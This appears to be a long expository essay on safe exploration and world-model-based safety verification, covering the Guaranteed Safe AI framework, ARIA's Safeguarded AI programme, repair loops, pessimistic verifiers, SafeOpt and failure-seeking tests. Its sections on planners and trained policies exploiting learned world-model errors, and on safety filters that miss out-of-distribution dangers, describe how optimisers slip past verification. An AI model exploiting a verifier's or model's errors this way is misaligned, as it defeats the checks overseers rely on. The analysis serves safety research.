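Berkenkamp and colleagues accept that a learner with unknown lengthscales must eventually explore the entire domain, because a bump could lie anywhere it hasn't looked. The simplest way to ensure this is to force some exploration regardless of the model's predictions. In Wang and de Freitas's example, the narrow peak rises above the broad hill on a little over 2% of the interval. If sixty points were chosen at random, at least one would land there about three times in four, more often than with the standard search.

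Forced exploration works well in that example because the domain has one dimension. With ten cells per axis, one dimension has 10 cells, two have 100 and six have a million. At one evaluation per minute, visiting every cell in six dimensions takes almost two years. Random sampling needs about three million evaluations for a 95% chance of hitting one particular cell. Halving the cell width in six dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 64, and a search that visits every cell can still miss a peak much narrower than a cell.

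The learner also has to decide how to spread these evaluations over time. If it explores at random in 1% of rounds, it makes a million random evaluations in 100 million rounds, but its regret grows in proportion to time because it never explores less. If it explores with probability 1/√t in round t, the average loss per round from exploration shrinks to zero, but the learner needs about 250 billion rounds to make a million random evaluations.

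In tasks with several steps, random actions also have to bring the learner to the right place. With two actions per step, a particular sequence of 20 actions is one of 1,048,576 possible sequences.

Assumptions about structure can greatly reduce the number of evaluations needed. Suppose the designer assumes that the function is a sum of six one-dimensional functions, one for each input. The designer then only needs to start from one cell and vary one input at a time. With ten cells per axis and no noise, this takes 1 + 6 × 9 = 55 evaluations instead of a million.

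### What tests on visited data can't reveal

Those 55 evaluations can't show whether the assumption that made them sufficient is true, because whatever the function is, some sum of six one-dimensional functions matches it exactly at all 55 points. The fit would be perfect even if two inputs interacted strongly and the best combination required changing both. Testing for interactions requires at least one point where two inputs have changed together.

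The same limit applies to every test that uses only visited data. Take two environments that differ only in a region R, one with an excellent option hidden there and one without. Until the learner enters R, it receives the same data in both (or, with noise, data with the same probabilities), so it also makes the same choices. Whatever the test does with those data, it must raise the alarm equally often in the two environments. Therefore

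chance of detecting the hidden option ≤ false-alarm rate + chance that the learner enters R.

If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time and the learner has a 1% chance of entering R, the test detects the hidden option at most 6% of the time. Neither more data from outside R nor a more sophisticated test can raise this limit. It rises only if the learner becomes more likely to enter R or if more false alarms are tolerated.

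An assumption that links R to the places the learner has visited excludes one of the two environments. If the designer knows that a function can't change by more than 2 per unit of distance, a value of 0 at one point means the value half a unit away is at most 1. A known lengthscale and norm bound provide a similar limit for a Gaussian process. But a lengthscale estimated from visited points applies to R only if the function varies at the same rate in both places, and that assumption failed in Berkenkamp and colleagues' example.

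Tests on visited data can show that rewards on a well-travelled route depend on the weather, come in streaks or vary more than the designer assumed. In Fan and Glynn's results, however, the risk of a long absence from the best option depends on that option's noise, and the unlucky learner has almost stopped trying it. Thousands of trips on route A measure A's noise very precisely, but they help estimate B's only if the designer has reason to think that the two routes are equally variable.

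## What does this imply for a world model used to verify safety?

Some AI researchers want to use world models to prove, before an AI system acts, that its actions won't cause unacceptable harm. Mistakes in such a model could do far more damage than a florist's wrong model of demand, which loses sales.

### A guarantee relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such proposals with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. For instance, it might require that the chance of a crash on any trip be at most 1%. The verifier checks the system against the specification and the model, and produces evidence that others can audit, such as a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

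This can work even if nobody understands how the AI system reaches its decisions. But the guarantee applies to the world as modelled, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong. They ask for a model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allows for more outcomes than can occur. They also want it to include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable.

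In their simplest calculation, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan proved safe over n steps then satisfies the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, this bound is 90.5%. Raising the bound to 99% requires an ε of about 0.01%.

The ε in this formula must be the model's error rate on the plan the system will actually follow. An error rate from ordinary driving may be far too low. The planner searches for the highest predicted reward, and a plan's predicted reward can be unusually high because the model fails to predict a danger in it.

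Dalrymple launched a £59m programme called Safeguarded AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop these ideas. It originally aimed to demonstrate AI under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical settings, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper". ARIA cancelled a planned competition for machine-learning teams because, as Dalrymple explained in its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway.

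*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18m set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof. In it, Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, reports £22m for eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA has dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, but existing projects of that kind continue. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

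In cybersecurity, much of the world model describes code and hardware that people designed, so its errors should be easier to find than those in a model of traffic or weather. But Ammann also lists power grids, transport and medical devices as later applications. The revised plan also includes two kinds of feedback. When a proof attempt fails, the tools should keep the counterexample and use it in the next search. Once a system is running, a monitor should check whether observations are consistent with the model of its environment. Finding errors in the model requires these observations of the real system, because a counterexample only shows that a plan fails within the model.

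### The repair loop

One way to use such observations is a repair loop:

1. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward among those that the verifier passes.
2. The operator runs the plan.
3. If the plan causes an accident, the operator adds the accident to the data and refits the model.
4. The verifier checks the plans against the new model, and the planner chooses again.

Robotics researchers already use loops like this to improve task performance. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a system that trains a robot policy inside a world model and feeds the updated policy's attempts back into the model. It feeds them back because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only the updated policy visits.

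Let h be a plan's true hazard (its chance of an accident per run), ĥ the hazard according to the model, and L the limit in the specification. The model can make two kinds of mistake about whether a plan is allowed:

- A false-safe error, where ĥ ≤ L < h. The verifier passes a dangerous plan.
- A false-danger error, where h ≤ L < ĥ. The verifier rejects a safe plan.

The loop corrects a false-safe error if the plan that the model wrongly predicts is safe has the highest predicted reward among the permitted plans, because the planner then chooses that plan and its accidents enter the data. The planner never chooses a plan with a false-danger error, whatever its reward, so the loop collects no evidence about that plan.

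If the loop settles on a plan whose hazard the model predicts correctly, that plan is safe. A false-danger error may still make the loop miss a better plan. This is the same one-sided bias as in the Kumar-Becker inequality.

### Three routes and a 1% limit

Suppose a delivery company limits the hazard to 1% per trip and can choose among three routes.

| Route | Reward per trip | Modelled hazard | True hazard |
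|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 3 | 7 | 3% | 0.01% |

The verifier passes routes 1 and 2, and the planner chooses route 1 for its higher reward. The first accident comes after 50 trips on average. The operator refits the model, which now estimates route 1's hazard at about 2%, and the verifier rejects the route. The planner switches to route 2, where the first accident comes after 20 trips on average, and the verifier then rejects that route too.

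Only route 3 remains, and the verifier rejects it because the model puts its hazard at 3%. The company has had two accidents in about 70 trips and now has no permitted route. If it had used route 3 from the start, the chance of any accident in 70 trips would have been 0.7%. The model is now right about both dangerous routes but still overestimates the hazard of the safe one.

Raising the limit makes matters worse. Route 3 passes only if the limit is at least 3%, but that limit also allows route 1 again, with its hazard of 2% and its reward of 10, so the planner goes back to route 1.

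Each repair may also take more than one accident. There is about a 13% chance that the first 100 trips on route 1 have no accidents. If the first accident then happens on trip 120, the observed accident rate is 0.83%. A model fitted to that rate alone passes route 1 again, and the loop needs another accident to reject it.

Under an optimistic rule that permits every plan that is safe under at least one model in the confidence set, the learner would find route 3 if one of those models put the route's hazard below 1%. But the rule would also permit dangerous routes until the data ruled out every model under which they were safe. Learning by trial is acceptable when a trial risks only a poor reward, but not when it could cause a serious accident.

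### Are the remaining errors harmless?

A defender of the loop could argue that it errs on the side of caution. The operator may lose some reward, but the loop finds the false-safe errors in plans with high predicted reward, and the planner wouldn't choose the other dangerous plans anyway.

Route 2 is a counterexample. The model's error about route 2 was larger than its error about route 1, but it did no harm while the planner preferred route 1. Repairing the model of route 1 made route 2 the best permitted choice, which raised the hazard per trip from 2% to 5%. Errors that the planner doesn't currently act on are dormant. Each successful repair removes the planner's first choice and may activate the next dormant error.

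A new objective can have the same effect. Suppose the company has a safe route with a reward of 9 and a route 4 with a reward of 4. The modelled hazard on route 4 is 0.1%, but the true hazard is 20%. The planner doesn't choose route 4 for years. Then a new customer moves in along it and its reward rises to 12. The planner now chooses route 4, and the next trip has a 20% chance of an accident, although the model and the verifier's proof haven't changed.

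A stronger planner can activate a dormant error even if the objective stays the same. Suppose one plan in 10,000 has a danger that the model misses and a higher predicted reward than any safe plan. A planner that samples 300 plans at random has a 3% chance of including such a plan. With 9,000 samples the chance is 59%, and with 36,000 it is 97%. An operator who tested the loop with the first planner could easily conclude that the model was sound.

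The loop also assumes that the operator can recover from each accident and try again. Regret bounds for optimistic learners depend on a similar assumption, that the loss in each episode is limited and the next episode starts afresh. If a plan that the model wrongly judged safe destroys a chemical plant on its first run, the resulting data come too late to prevent the accident.

The worst accidents are the most likely to be missing from the training data, because operators avoid causing them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated car that has to avoid two dangerous regions. The training data contained no examples of the car entering one of them, and the world model predicted that a car driving into it would jump out to a safe position. A safety filter, a program that overrides dangerous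 actions, can wrongly learn from such predictions that driving into the region is safe.

### What a clean record can establish

Some hazards are too rare for the loop to detect. If a plan has probability h of an accident on each run and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without an accident is (1 − h)ⁿ. For h = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. So 300 runs without an accident rule out, at 95% confidence, only accident probabilities above about 1% per run.

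After n clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. It takes about 3,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to 0.1%, and about three million to reach one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, which suggests a failure rate probably below one per million miles. The 95% limit is higher, at three failures per million miles, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still complete a clean million miles 37% of the time.

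They add that even this inference depends on conditions staying the same. For instance, human drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them. In a repair loop, the plan also changes after every refit, so clean runs of the old plan are weak evidence about the new one.

The operator also cannot choose a plan for its clean record and then count that record as proof that the plan is safe. If 100 plans each have a 1% chance of a hazard per run, about five will complete 300 clean runs by luck.

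### Repairs that miss the cause

Suppose ice causes the accidents on route 1, and the model includes departure times but not ice. After a first accident at 7:00, the refitted model predicts that 7:00 departures are dangerous, so the planner sends the next van at 7:15, over the same ice. Each repair fits the data, but accidents happen again at different times. If the operator bars the route altogether, the company also loses it on dry days, when it may be safe.

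Safety filters for robots face the same trade-off. Many work from a latent state, a compressed description of the robot's camera images that the world model has learned. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike. It then has to refuse some safe actions in order to rarely accept dangerous ones. Of the three designs the paper compares, the one that gave the filter its own encoder, trained for safety, confused the fewest safe and dangerous cases, refused the fewest safe actions, and reached the most goals.

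A missing variable can also leave the model confident. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. An existing filter from Seo and colleagues guards against unfamiliar situations by measuring how much an ensemble of predictors disagrees. The disagreement stayed low throughout the zone because all the predictors had learned from data that didn't include the zone. The truth was outside the range of their predictions, which makes this an excluded error. The filter allowed the car to hit an obstacle, as did the other existing filters in the test.

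Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the robot observes next, and becomes more cautious when the two differ. It detected the extra speed and steered the car away in time. This works when a mismatch appears before the accident. There might be no warning if the car enters the zone right next to the obstacle, and there would be none if a plan's first visible error is the accident.

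### Planners that exploit learned world models

Some exploitation is almost unavoidable in theory. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model f exploitable if it reverses the true order of two policies. With p as the true environment, this means that there are policies π and π′ for which

J(p,π) > J(p,π′) but J(f,π′) > J(f,π).

The paper proves that such a pair exists unless f and p rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and requires a set of policies that includes every small variation on at least one of its members. If the two rankings differ, some small change of policy within the set raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. The policies before and after that change form the pair.

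A reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also limits its size. Let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities at any state and action, measured as the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Then f can't prefer π′ by more than ε while p prefers π by more than ε, as long as the planner's effective horizon (roughly, the number of steps that count) is less than

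√(ε/δ).

With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the safe horizon is 10 steps. Planning 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance requires a δ of about 0.00001, a hundred times smaller. A repair loop can't establish that δ is this small, because δ covers every state and action and the loop tests only those its own plans reach.

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often real planners run into this problem. The planners use a world model to predict the outcomes of thousands of action sequences, and prefer the one whose predicted outcome is closest to an image of the goal. The researchers also had a sequence known to work for each task, so they could tell whether a planner failed because it never tried a good sequence or because the model ranked a bad one higher.

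On 112 simulated robot-arm tasks from the Metaworld benchmark, with the world model DINO-WM, the action sequence with the best predicted outcome failed 68 times. In all 68 cases, the real outcome was further from the goal than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. The distance measure worked well on real outcomes, ranking a random success ahead of a random failure 94% of the time. On predicted outcomes it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

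A search four times as large found sequences with better predictions on 108 of the 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM. With a second model, JEPA-WM, they rose from 27 to 34, a change that could be due to chance. Jia and colleagues attribute the failures to the optimiser's curse: the option with the best estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high. If N options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the highest estimate will be too high by about σ√(2 ln N). This gives 4.1σ for the original Metaworld search, which scored 4,500 sequences, and 4.4σ for the larger one, which scored 18,000. These figures are only a rough guide because the real search adapts its samples as it goes.

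Acting without the model could work better than planning with it. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, averaging 30 similar recorded demonstrations succeeded 127 times, while using the model to choose one of the same 30 succeeded at most 87 times. Much of the advantage over model-based planning came from placing the robot's hand correctly, and finding the right demonstrations required knowing where the hand should end up.

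On PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, most of the planners' failures instead happened because the search missed good sequences that the model would have ranked above the chosen ones. A larger search raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. Jia and colleagues then degraded the PushT model by storing its numbers at lower precision, while keeping the tasks and the planner the same. At 6 bits, the model ranked a bad sequence above a good one in 80% of DINO-WM's failures, up from 22%. This is good evidence that the exploitation is caused by the model's errors rather than by something about the robot-arm tasks.

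*When More Planning Hurts* (2026) found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. A planner given 4, 8 or 12 rounds of improvement succeeded 9, 8 and 7 times, respectively. All the changes occurred in one of eight groups of scenes, so this result adds little evidence.

Policies that train inside a world model can also learn to exploit it. *WoVR* (2026) describes how small errors build up over a long simulated attempt until the model shows the robot succeeding where it would fail in reality. Training then rewards whatever produced the false success. To reduce this, *WoVR* starts simulated attempts near the critical moments of a task, which leaves fewer steps for errors to accumulate.

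Training in an imperfect model can still be worthwhile. In *HaWMPO* (2026), all the methods trained robot policies in a world model that stayed fixed. The paper's method, which penalises simulated attempts that look unreliable, reached an average success rate of 63.7%, compared with 48.7% for the starting policy and 56.8% for an earlier method called WMPO.

Some planning failures have causes other than exploitation. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that received only the first image and then relied on its own predictions succeeded in 23% of episodes when it planned five steps ahead and 36% when it planned thirty. With a new observation after every action, the rates were 30% and 52%. If exploitation had been the main problem, planning further ahead would probably have lowered the success rates, because errors would have had more steps to build up.

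### Where local accuracy is enough

The repair loop is easier to defend when the planner, its objective and its surroundings never change and the operator can recover from every accident. Once the loop has settled, the planner keeps choosing the same plan, so the model only has to be accurate about that plan and avoid rating a worse one above it. Dormant errors then continue to have no effect on the planner's choice. A factory robot that repeats one task behind a fence may nearly meet these conditions.

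Experiments support the idea that a model can be wrong about much of the world and still be useful. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tested 48 simulated types of model, adding noise either to details that affected the planner's decisions or to details that did not. Only the first kind changed the success rate. Two models whose total errors were within 1% of each other had success rates 60 percentage points apart.

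In the same experiments, one learned model had small errors on every variable but never predicted that the agent would pick up a key it needed, and the agent never reached its goal. A low average error therefore gives a verifier little assurance if a single missed event can decide the outcome.

World models can also predict fairly well how existing policies will perform. *WoVR+* (2026) tested two robot policies on three tasks, running each policy on each task 120 times in the world model and 120 times on a real robot. The simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.97. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 over a wider range of policies, although false successes distorted some of its predictions.

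These tests used policies that the researchers had already chosen. A planner that searches the same model for the best-looking plan is much more likely to choose one that looks good because of the model's errors. *WoVR+* also used its world model to generate extra training data for a robot. The extra data raised the robot's success rate from 71% to 91% when every attempt began from a fixed arrangement, but only from 72.7% to 76.6% when the starting arrangement varied at random.

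A high correlation between simulated and real success rates is also not enough to verify a safety limit. *PiL-World* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94, but the two rates still differed by 12 percentage points on average (63 points for another model, Ctrl-World). A 12-point error may be small enough to choose the better of two policies, but a verifier with a 1% hazard limit needs far smaller errors. Even 120 real runs without an accident would be consistent with a hazard of about 2.5%.

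## Can pessimism or independent testing cover the remaining errors?

A planner can exploit the errors of a verifier that relies on a single best estimate. A stricter verifier passes a plan only if it is safe under every model in the confidence set.

### Verifying against the whole set

Let H(f,π) be the hazard of plan π if model f is true, and let L again be the limit in the specification. The verifier passes π only if H(f,π) ≤ L for every f in the set. The proof that this works takes two lines, with p again as the true environment:

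1. If p is in the set, H(p,π) is at most the highest H(f,π) in the set.
2. If π has passed, that highest value is at most L, so H(p,π) ≤ L.

If p is in the set, no dangerous plan passes, no matter how many plans the planner searches.

The first line depends on the same assumption as the proof for optimism. Suppose every model in the delivery company's set puts route 1's hazard between 0.05% and 0.3%, but the true figure is 2%. The route meets the 1% limit under all of them, so the verifier certifies it. An auditor could recheck the whole proof and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the set.

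An optimistic learner loses some reward each day if its set of models excludes the truth about a good route. When a pessimistic verifier's set excludes the truth about a dangerous route, the operator is wrongly assured that the route is safe and may drop other precautions. Pessimism also doesn't correct wrongful rejections. If every model in the set wrongly rates route 3 as dangerous, a safety check rejects it whether the check uses the best case or the worst.

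A very wide set of models causes a different problem, because almost any plan will look dangerous under some model in it. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that early in learning there may be no policy that meets a pessimistic constraint. Without other evidence about a plan, it takes about 300 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that its hazard is below 1%, and the verifier blocks those runs. Pessimistic designs therefore need a source of safe experience, such as a mentor, a few options known to be safe, or a cautious policy to fall back on.

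### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns from a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent assigns each world model a probability and updates it with experience. At each step it keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β. If five models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%, an agent with β = 0.9 keeps the first three. It then follows the policy whose worst-case reward across the kept models is highest.

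To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs. It then calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if this amount exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

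1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the agent's initial probability for the true environment p. The number c compares p with a second model, p_E, which makes the same predictions as p until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. It is the initial probability of p_E divided by that of p.

Until E happens, no observation can raise the probability of p relative to p_E, so p_E stays c times as probable as p. The models that the agent leaves out have a total probability below 1 − β, so the agent must have kept p_E if its probability exceeds 1 − β. An action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either prefers another action or asks the mentor. The proof can fail only if misleading data make p very improbable, and the chance that p's probability ever falls to 1/k of its initial value is at most 1/k.

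This is a clever use of the limit on tests with visited data, because that limit also keeps the agent from ruling out the warning model. The designers don't need to describe the accident they fear.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.9999999. If a period under the mentor's control first raises the probability of p to 50%, β = 0.999995 is enough.

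The theorem applies to harmless novelties as well as accidents. "A van takes route 3" is also an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not take route 3 until the mentor has done so. The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing differently among familiar actions. In one example, heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

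These results assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are both in the agent's model classes, that real rewards stay above some positive minimum, and that the model class contains p_E for each event of concern. Cohen and Hutter ensure the last condition by including every model that a computer can run within certain time and memory limits. The theorem doesn't cover events that the mentor causes or that have already happened once. The performance results hold only in the long run and set no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

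Cohen and Hutter's largest class contains essentially every computable environment, which makes the first assumption almost harmless, but no real computer could plan with a class that large. A practical version would need a much smaller class, and the true environment might then lie outside it.

### Expanding from a certified region

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is more practical. It searches for the input with the highest value while trying never to test one whose value is below a safety threshold. Engineers have used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe how it works:

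1. The designer supplies at least one input known to be safe and a limit m on how steeply the function can change.
2. A Gaussian process gives a lower and an upper bound on the function at each input.
3. If a certified input x has lower bound ℓ(x), SafeOpt also certifies every input x′ for which ℓ(x) − m × (distance from x to x′) is at least the threshold.
4. Among the certified inputs, SafeOpt picks out those that could be the best and those that could help to certify new ones. It tests the one with the widest interval.

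Suppose the threshold is 0, m is 2, and the lower bound at the starting input of 0 is 0.6. SafeOpt certifies every input between −0.3 and 0.3. If a test at 0.3 then gives a lower bound of 0.4 there, the certified region extends to 0.5.

Now suppose the function falls below the threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, then rises to its maximum at 1.5. SafeOpt can't cross the gap, so it never tests the best input even if all its assumptions are correct. Its guarantee covers only the best input it can reach through certified steps.

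SafeOpt can also stop too early on a region with no gap. At each input, it intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones, so once an interval excludes the true value, all later ones do too. If the upper bound at the edge of the region is too low, SafeOpt calculates that testing there couldn't certify any new inputs. It then never collects the data that would correct the false-danger errors on safe inputs beyond the edge.

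The bounds also assume a limit on the function's norm, the measure of roughness in Bull's theorem. Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when this limit is wrong. They did 10,000 runs on each of 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. In the runs that used a norm limit, they allowed a 1% probability of failure.

| How the search sets its bounds | Runs with a safety violation | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
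|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width of 2 standard deviations either way | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Assumed norm 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Assumed norm 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Assumed norm 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (slope and noise limits only) | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With an assumed norm of 2.5, the average violation rate was below 1%, but the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, and the worst function had a rate of 13.38%. The two unsafe versions of SafeOpt also performed better than the safe ones, so a developer who compared only performance would choose an unsafe version. Every implementation that Fiedler and colleagues knew of used a rule of thumb, such as a fixed width of 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations, instead of the bounds the proofs require.

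A correct norm isn't enough if another setting is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues made the lengthscale four times too long, SafeOpt violated the threshold in 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) also found violations when the lengthscale was wrong, and proposes a method that keeps the long-run rate of violations below a chosen target without relying on the model. In one experiment the target was 30%, which might suit a search where a violation wastes a test, but not one where it injures someone.

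Nobody can currently derive the norm limit from ordinary engineering knowledge, according to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), which concludes that algorithms like SafeOpt can't ensure safety in practice while they depend on such a limit. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from data instead, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for a search that does so. Such a guarantee still needs some assumption about how the function behaves at points the search hasn't evaluated.

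LoSBO, Fiedler and colleagues' own method, certifies inputs using only the slope limit m and a limit E on measurement noise. If a test at x gives the result y, the true value at x is at least y − E, so the value at x′ is at least y − E − m × (distance from x to x′). LoSBO certifies x′ if this lower bound is at or above the threshold. The Gaussian process only helps to choose which certified input to test next, so a bad model can waste tests but can't make the search unsafe.

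How steeply a machine's behaviour changes is probably easier for an engineer to judge than its norm. But LoSBO achieved its perfect record in the table using a slope limit that Fiedler and colleagues calculated from the true function and then raised by 10%. A real user doesn't have the true function, and estimating the slope from tests would require tests already known to be safe. LoSBO also has no guarantee that it will explore well, although it did in these experiments.

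### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about safety

For tasks with many steps, some recent designs use the most favourable model in a confidence set to pursue high reward and the least favourable model in the same set to check safety. Ganguly and colleagues extend this approach to a learner whose environment also responds to an adversary's actions.

Optimism about reward isn't enough to make the certified region grow, because the evidence needed to certify a valuable new policy may come from a place with little reward. For example, the delivery company might learn how its vans handle a steep road by driving up a safe hill where it has no customers. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides learning into two stages. The learner first ignores reward and runs whichever certified policy takes it through the most uncertain states. When the certified set is large enough,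 the learner switches to collecting reward.

The learner provably stays safe and finds a near-optimal policy in a finite number of episodes, provided that its model is calibrated and it starts with at least one safe policy. For tasks with camera images, a neural-network world model replaced the Gaussian process. That version had significantly fewer violations than the methods it was compared with, but the proof doesn't cover it.

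SOOPER, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combines the two stages. It starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data, and gives the learner a budget d for the expected total cost of an episode. If an accident costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, a budget of 0.01 roughly corresponds to the company's 1% limit. The learner takes its next planned action only if

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy < d.

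Otherwise it switches to the cautious policy. Finding the worst model in the set takes too much computation, so SOOPER plans with the best estimate and adds a penalty proportional to σ to the cost. This mirrors SOMBRL's reward bonus.

Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4, the best estimate of the remaining cost is 3 and the penalty is 2. The total is 9, so the learner continues. If the cost so far then rises to 5 and the estimated remaining cost to 4, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over.

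During training in the world model, a simulated episode ends wherever this switch would happen. The learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would collect from there. This favors plans that are both safer and more rewarding than handing over control. SOOPER also adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward, which encourages the learner to gather the evidence that expands the certified region.

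In five simulated tasks where the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics, SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout. In an experiment with five random seeds, a real radio-controlled car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. SOOPER earned roughly twice as much reward as the cautious policy and again stayed within its budget.

The safety theorem assumes that the confidence set always contains the truth and that the designer knows a bound on the norm, the same bound that nobody can yet derive for SafeOpt. If all the networks in an ensemble make the same wrong prediction that a slippery road is safe, σ and the penalty based on it are close to zero, so the cautious policy takes over too late. The budget also limits only the average cost, so it can permit a few very bad episodes. The paper leaves stronger limits for particular states to future work.

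These designs can correct a false-danger error if the set still contains a model under which the plan is safe. SageDynX, the algorithm in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), looks for reward among all policies that are safe under at least one model in the set, and explores only where it needs evidence about a promising policy. If every model wrongly rates a policy as dangerous, SageDynX excludes that policy even from its optimistic search.

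### Random tests

Someone other than the planner can also choose what to test. A tester who picks plans at random, regardless of their predicted reward or hazard, will eventually reach every kind of error. If the list of plans is finite, this requires no assumption about where the model is wrong. The tester must still recognise a failure and run the tests under the conditions the system will face.

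The drawback of independent testing is the number of tests it needs. In the earlier case, one plan in 10,000 has a danger that the model misses. If that plan causes an accident in 2% of runs, a tester who picks a random plan for each run will see the accident once in 500,000 runs on average, but a strong planner may choose the dangerous plan on its first day. A low accident rate in random tests is therefore weak evidence that the planner's chosen plan is safe.

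Random testing works better when the list of plans is short. If the tester includes rejected plans as well as permitted ones, route 3 gets tested, which never happened in the repair loop. Suppose the tester sends vans along it until one has an accident or they complete 300 clean trips. If the true hazard is 0.01% per trip, the route has a 97% chance of reaching 300 clean trips. If the model's estimate of 3% is right, the test almost certainly ends in an accident, after 33 trips on average.

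Correcting the false-danger error therefore means risking about one accident if the model is right. That may be acceptable when the accident would scratch a van, but not when it would happen at a chemical plant. Tests on a closed track or in a simulator reduce the harm, but they are reliable only if the track or simulator reproduces whatever makes the plan dangerous.

### Searching for failures

A tester can save runs by looking for failures directly, for example by searching for permitted plans that might cause accidents, whatever their reward. Route 4, which has an unnoticed 20% chance of an accident on each run, would be an early target because the company has never used it. Fourteen trial runs there have a 96% chance of producing at least one accident, so the tester would probably discover the hazard before a new customer gives the planner a reason to choose the route.

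To find excluded errors, the tester has to compare the model with something outside it: real outcomes, a different model or a person's judgement. Searching for the highest hazard the model predicts finds only dangers that the model already represents. Searching for disagreement within the confidence set finds only places where the set is wide, which are admitted errors.

A failure search also misses false-danger errors if it tests only permitted plans. To find these errors, the tester needs to search the rejected plans separately for safe ones.

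Deliberately difficult tests can find counterexamples, but they don't estimate the overall accident rate. If 20 of 100 such tests fail, the accident rate in normal use could still be tiny. If none fail, what we can conclude depends on how good the tests were at finding failures.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

People can look for mistakes that a model gives no sign of making. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) tested this in *Beat the Machine* with two classifiers that helped advertisers avoid unsuitable web pages, one detecting hate speech and the other adult content.

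Random checks are very inefficient for this problem. Attenberg and colleagues consider a classifier that correctly labels 95% of pages with hate speech and 95% of pages without it, when one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. It misses 5% of the hate speech pages, so a checker has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one miss, and will also come across about 1,000 false alarms.

Companies therefore usually take stratified samples. They divide pages into groups by the classifier's confidence score and check the same number from each group. This finds more errors because it includes more pages the classifier is unsure about, but most of the errors it finds are near misses.

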